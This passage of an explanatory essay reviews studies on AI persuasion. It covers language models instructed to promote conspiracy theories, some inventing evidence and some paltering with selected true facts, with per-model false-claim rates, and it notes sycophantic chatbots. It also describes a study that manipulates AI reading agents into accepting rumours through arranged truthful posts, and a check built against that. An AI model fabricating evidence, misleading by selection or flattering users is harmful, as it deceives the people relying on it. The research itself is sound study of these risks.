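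A chatbot can also mislead people because someone has told it to. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each participant then discussed the theory with a language model instructed to argue for or against it. The researchers measured belief on a 0-to-100 scale before and after the conversation.

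In one study, GPT-4o was allowed to invent evidence. In the next, the researchers told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. Another AI system checked the claims against the internet.

| | Free to invent evidence | Accuracy rule |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belief when the model argued for the theory | +11.9 | +4.6 |
| Change in belief when it argued against | −12.9 | −11.0 |
| Clearly false claims when it argued for the theory | 22.8% | 5.9% |
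| Conversations in which it argued for the theory as instructed | 97% | 85% |

The rule cut the increase in belief by almost two-thirds but hardly affected the model's ability to talk people out of a theory. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory as instructed. In these conversations, it often started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average.

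When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was about 7.6 points, or 64% of its earlier effect. On these figures, weaker arguments account for somewhat more than half of the total reduction, and disobedience accounts for the rest. Costello and colleagues attribute more of the reduction to disobedience.

They attribute the remaining effect to paltering, for example by placing true claims side by side so that they imply something false. The rule did not remove every false claim. With about twelve checkable claims per conversation, a 5.9% rate of false claims is a little under one per conversation. But even in the most accurate quarter of conversations, belief rose by about 5 points.

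This makes it likely that true but selected evidence caused much of the persuasion. The evidence for this is indirect, because the researchers scored the accuracy of what the model said but not what it left out. They also recruited people separately for each study and did not preregister the study with the accuracy rule.

A final study allowed four newer models to invent evidence. Three of them mostly followed the instruction to promote conspiracy theories, but they differed greatly in how often they used false claims to do so.

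| Model | Clearly false claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Claude made far fewer false claims than Grok or Gemini but raised belief in the theory at least as much. This fits the finding by Allen, Tohidi and colleagues that falsehoods persuade no better than selected facts, though three models are too few to establish a pattern. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions.

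Participants in this study also wrote social media posts before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share them. Conversations against a theory reduced the share of people who would post in its favour by about 24 percentage points. Conversations in favour raised it by less than 9 points with Claude or Grok, and neither increase was statistically significant. People misled by an AI system may therefore be less likely to mislead others than the change in their beliefs suggests. But the posts were hypothetical, and people may be less careful when talking to a friend.

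### When the reader is another AI system

Some people now ask an AI system to read social media for them and report what happened. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether true posts could lead such a system to accept a rumour. They used 1,090 rumours about six news events from 2014 and 2015, including the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and the siege of a café in Sydney. Another AI system selected and arranged material from real reports so that the posts hinted at the rumour but none stated it as fact.

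In one case, the posts reported that Ahmed Merabet, a police officer, was present when the *Charlie Hebdo* attack began and that he had died. The reading system concluded that he was the first victim, although the posts did not establish the order of the deaths. In another case, posts about the Sydney siege gave a count of 13 people, and the system took this to be the number of hostages. The gambler's wife drew a similarly unsupported conclusion from the poker win.

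Each model read the posts and wrote down what it thought had happened. It then learned the rumour and judged whether the posts supported it. Twelve of the fourteen models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. The exceptions were Claude 4.5 Haiku at 42.4% and a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, at 55.4%. Hu and colleagues included unverified rumours as well as false ones, so these figures measure how often the models accepted a claim without enough support, not how often they believed something false.

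The fourteen models date from 2025 or earlier, and many are small. Current systems may do better, since acceptance of rumours fell from 91.5% for Claude 3 Haiku to 42.4% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. But the larger Qwen2.5 models accepted more rumours than the smallest one. Asking two small models to reason step by step also made them slightly more likely to accept rumours.

Consulting several readers helped little. When five runs of a model voted on each rumour, the majority accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the model family. A separate AI judge, which saw the posts and the five reports, accepted between 57.7% and 69.5%. All five runs had read the same posts, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

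Hu and colleagues also tried removing the post that most influenced a model when the model read it alone. This changed the model's verdict from true to false in 15.5% of cases, compared with 4.8% when they removed another post at random. But an influential post is not necessarily misleading. In artificial examples where the researchers knew all the facts, models responded in much the same way to posts that did establish a claim.

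### Checking for direct support

Hu and colleagues therefore built a check in which a language model classifies each post as proving the claim by itself, making it more plausible, counting against it or having no bearing on it. If the posts as a whole support the claim but none proves it, the check warns the reading system that the claim is unverified.

The researchers tried this on four open models with 158 rumours and 80 non-rumours. They counted a decision as correct if the model accepted a non-rumour or did not accept a rumour. The check raised accuracy by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points. In a version with fictional names and rewritten posts, the gain was 5.6 to 13.7 points.

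These gains are less impressive than they look, partly because models that received the check could also answer "uncertain", which they could not do before. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the extra option. Also, a model that never accepted anything would have scored 66%, because it would have been right about all 158 rumours. With the check, the four models scored between 68.3% and 76.8% on the version with fictional names, and lower on the original version.

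The check is also too strict for conclusions that rest on several items. It found a directly supporting post for only 39% of the non-rumours. Given the full list of forty companies that cut their prices, it would reject the conclusion that price cuts usually fail, because no single company proves that. It looks for gaps between the evidence and the claim, so if the list included only ten of the forty companies, it would not detect that the other thirty were missing.

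### Remedies for human readers

After the model had tried to convince participants of a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told them it might have used false information. A second AI conversation then rebutted each false claim. In the study where GPT-4o was free to invent evidence, belief fell by 15.4 points and ended slightly below where it had started. Participants received both the warning and the rebuttal, so the result doesn't show what a warning alone would do. If the model had used only true facts, there would be no false claims to rebut, and participants would need to hear what it had left out.

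A better warning might mention the full set from which the evidence was selected. For example, "These are 5 of our 50 customers" shows readers how much was left out, unlike a general notice that AI can be biased. A similar cue helped readers of fund advertisements in Koehler and Mercer's experiment, although that experiment involved no AI.

Experience might also teach people when to distrust an assistant. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with an assistant that argued always for the right answer, always for the wrong one, or for each half of the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, the unhelpful assistant persuaded them 48% of the time,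 compared with 38% for the helpful one.

This test used false answers, and feedback is harder to get on answers that are true but selected. A customer who checks the story about the household that halved its bills will find it accurate and may trust the assistant more. To judge whether the story is typical, she would need to know how most households fared, and her own heating bill next winter will add only one more case.

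Readers can ask an assistant for the opposing case. In the closest test here, Batista and Griffiths's chatbot contradicted people using true examples. This made them less confident but did not clearly help them find the rule. People may also dislike hearing the opposing case. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, participants preferred the sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased, but considered the disagreeable ones highly biased.

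If two AI systems argued opposite sides, the reader would not have to ask. Hu and colleagues cite work in which debate between models improved reasoning and factual accuracy, but exposing an omission is a different task. Readers might learn no more from two short answers by rival chatbots than players in the urn game learned from one ball from each side. If both systems learned from the same websites, neither could mention the company's unpublished survey.

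Links to sources are useful mainly against false or distorted claims, because a reader can check the source. If an assistant selects five satisfied customers as evidence, links to them would only confirm that those customers exist. A link can help with selection if it leads to a review of the evidence or a full set of results, where the reader may find what the assistant left out. The experiments by Batista and Griffiths, Costello and colleagues, and Jones and colleagues did not test the effect of links.

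A reader can also avoid building her guess into the question. Batista and Griffiths describe research by Leung and Urminsky (2025) on people who search for "caffeine health risks" or "caffeine health benefits" instead of "caffeine health effects". These people get results that match their wording, and they don't notice that the search was narrow. The insulation customer could ask what share of households saved money, and how anyone knows, instead of asking for evidence that insulation works.
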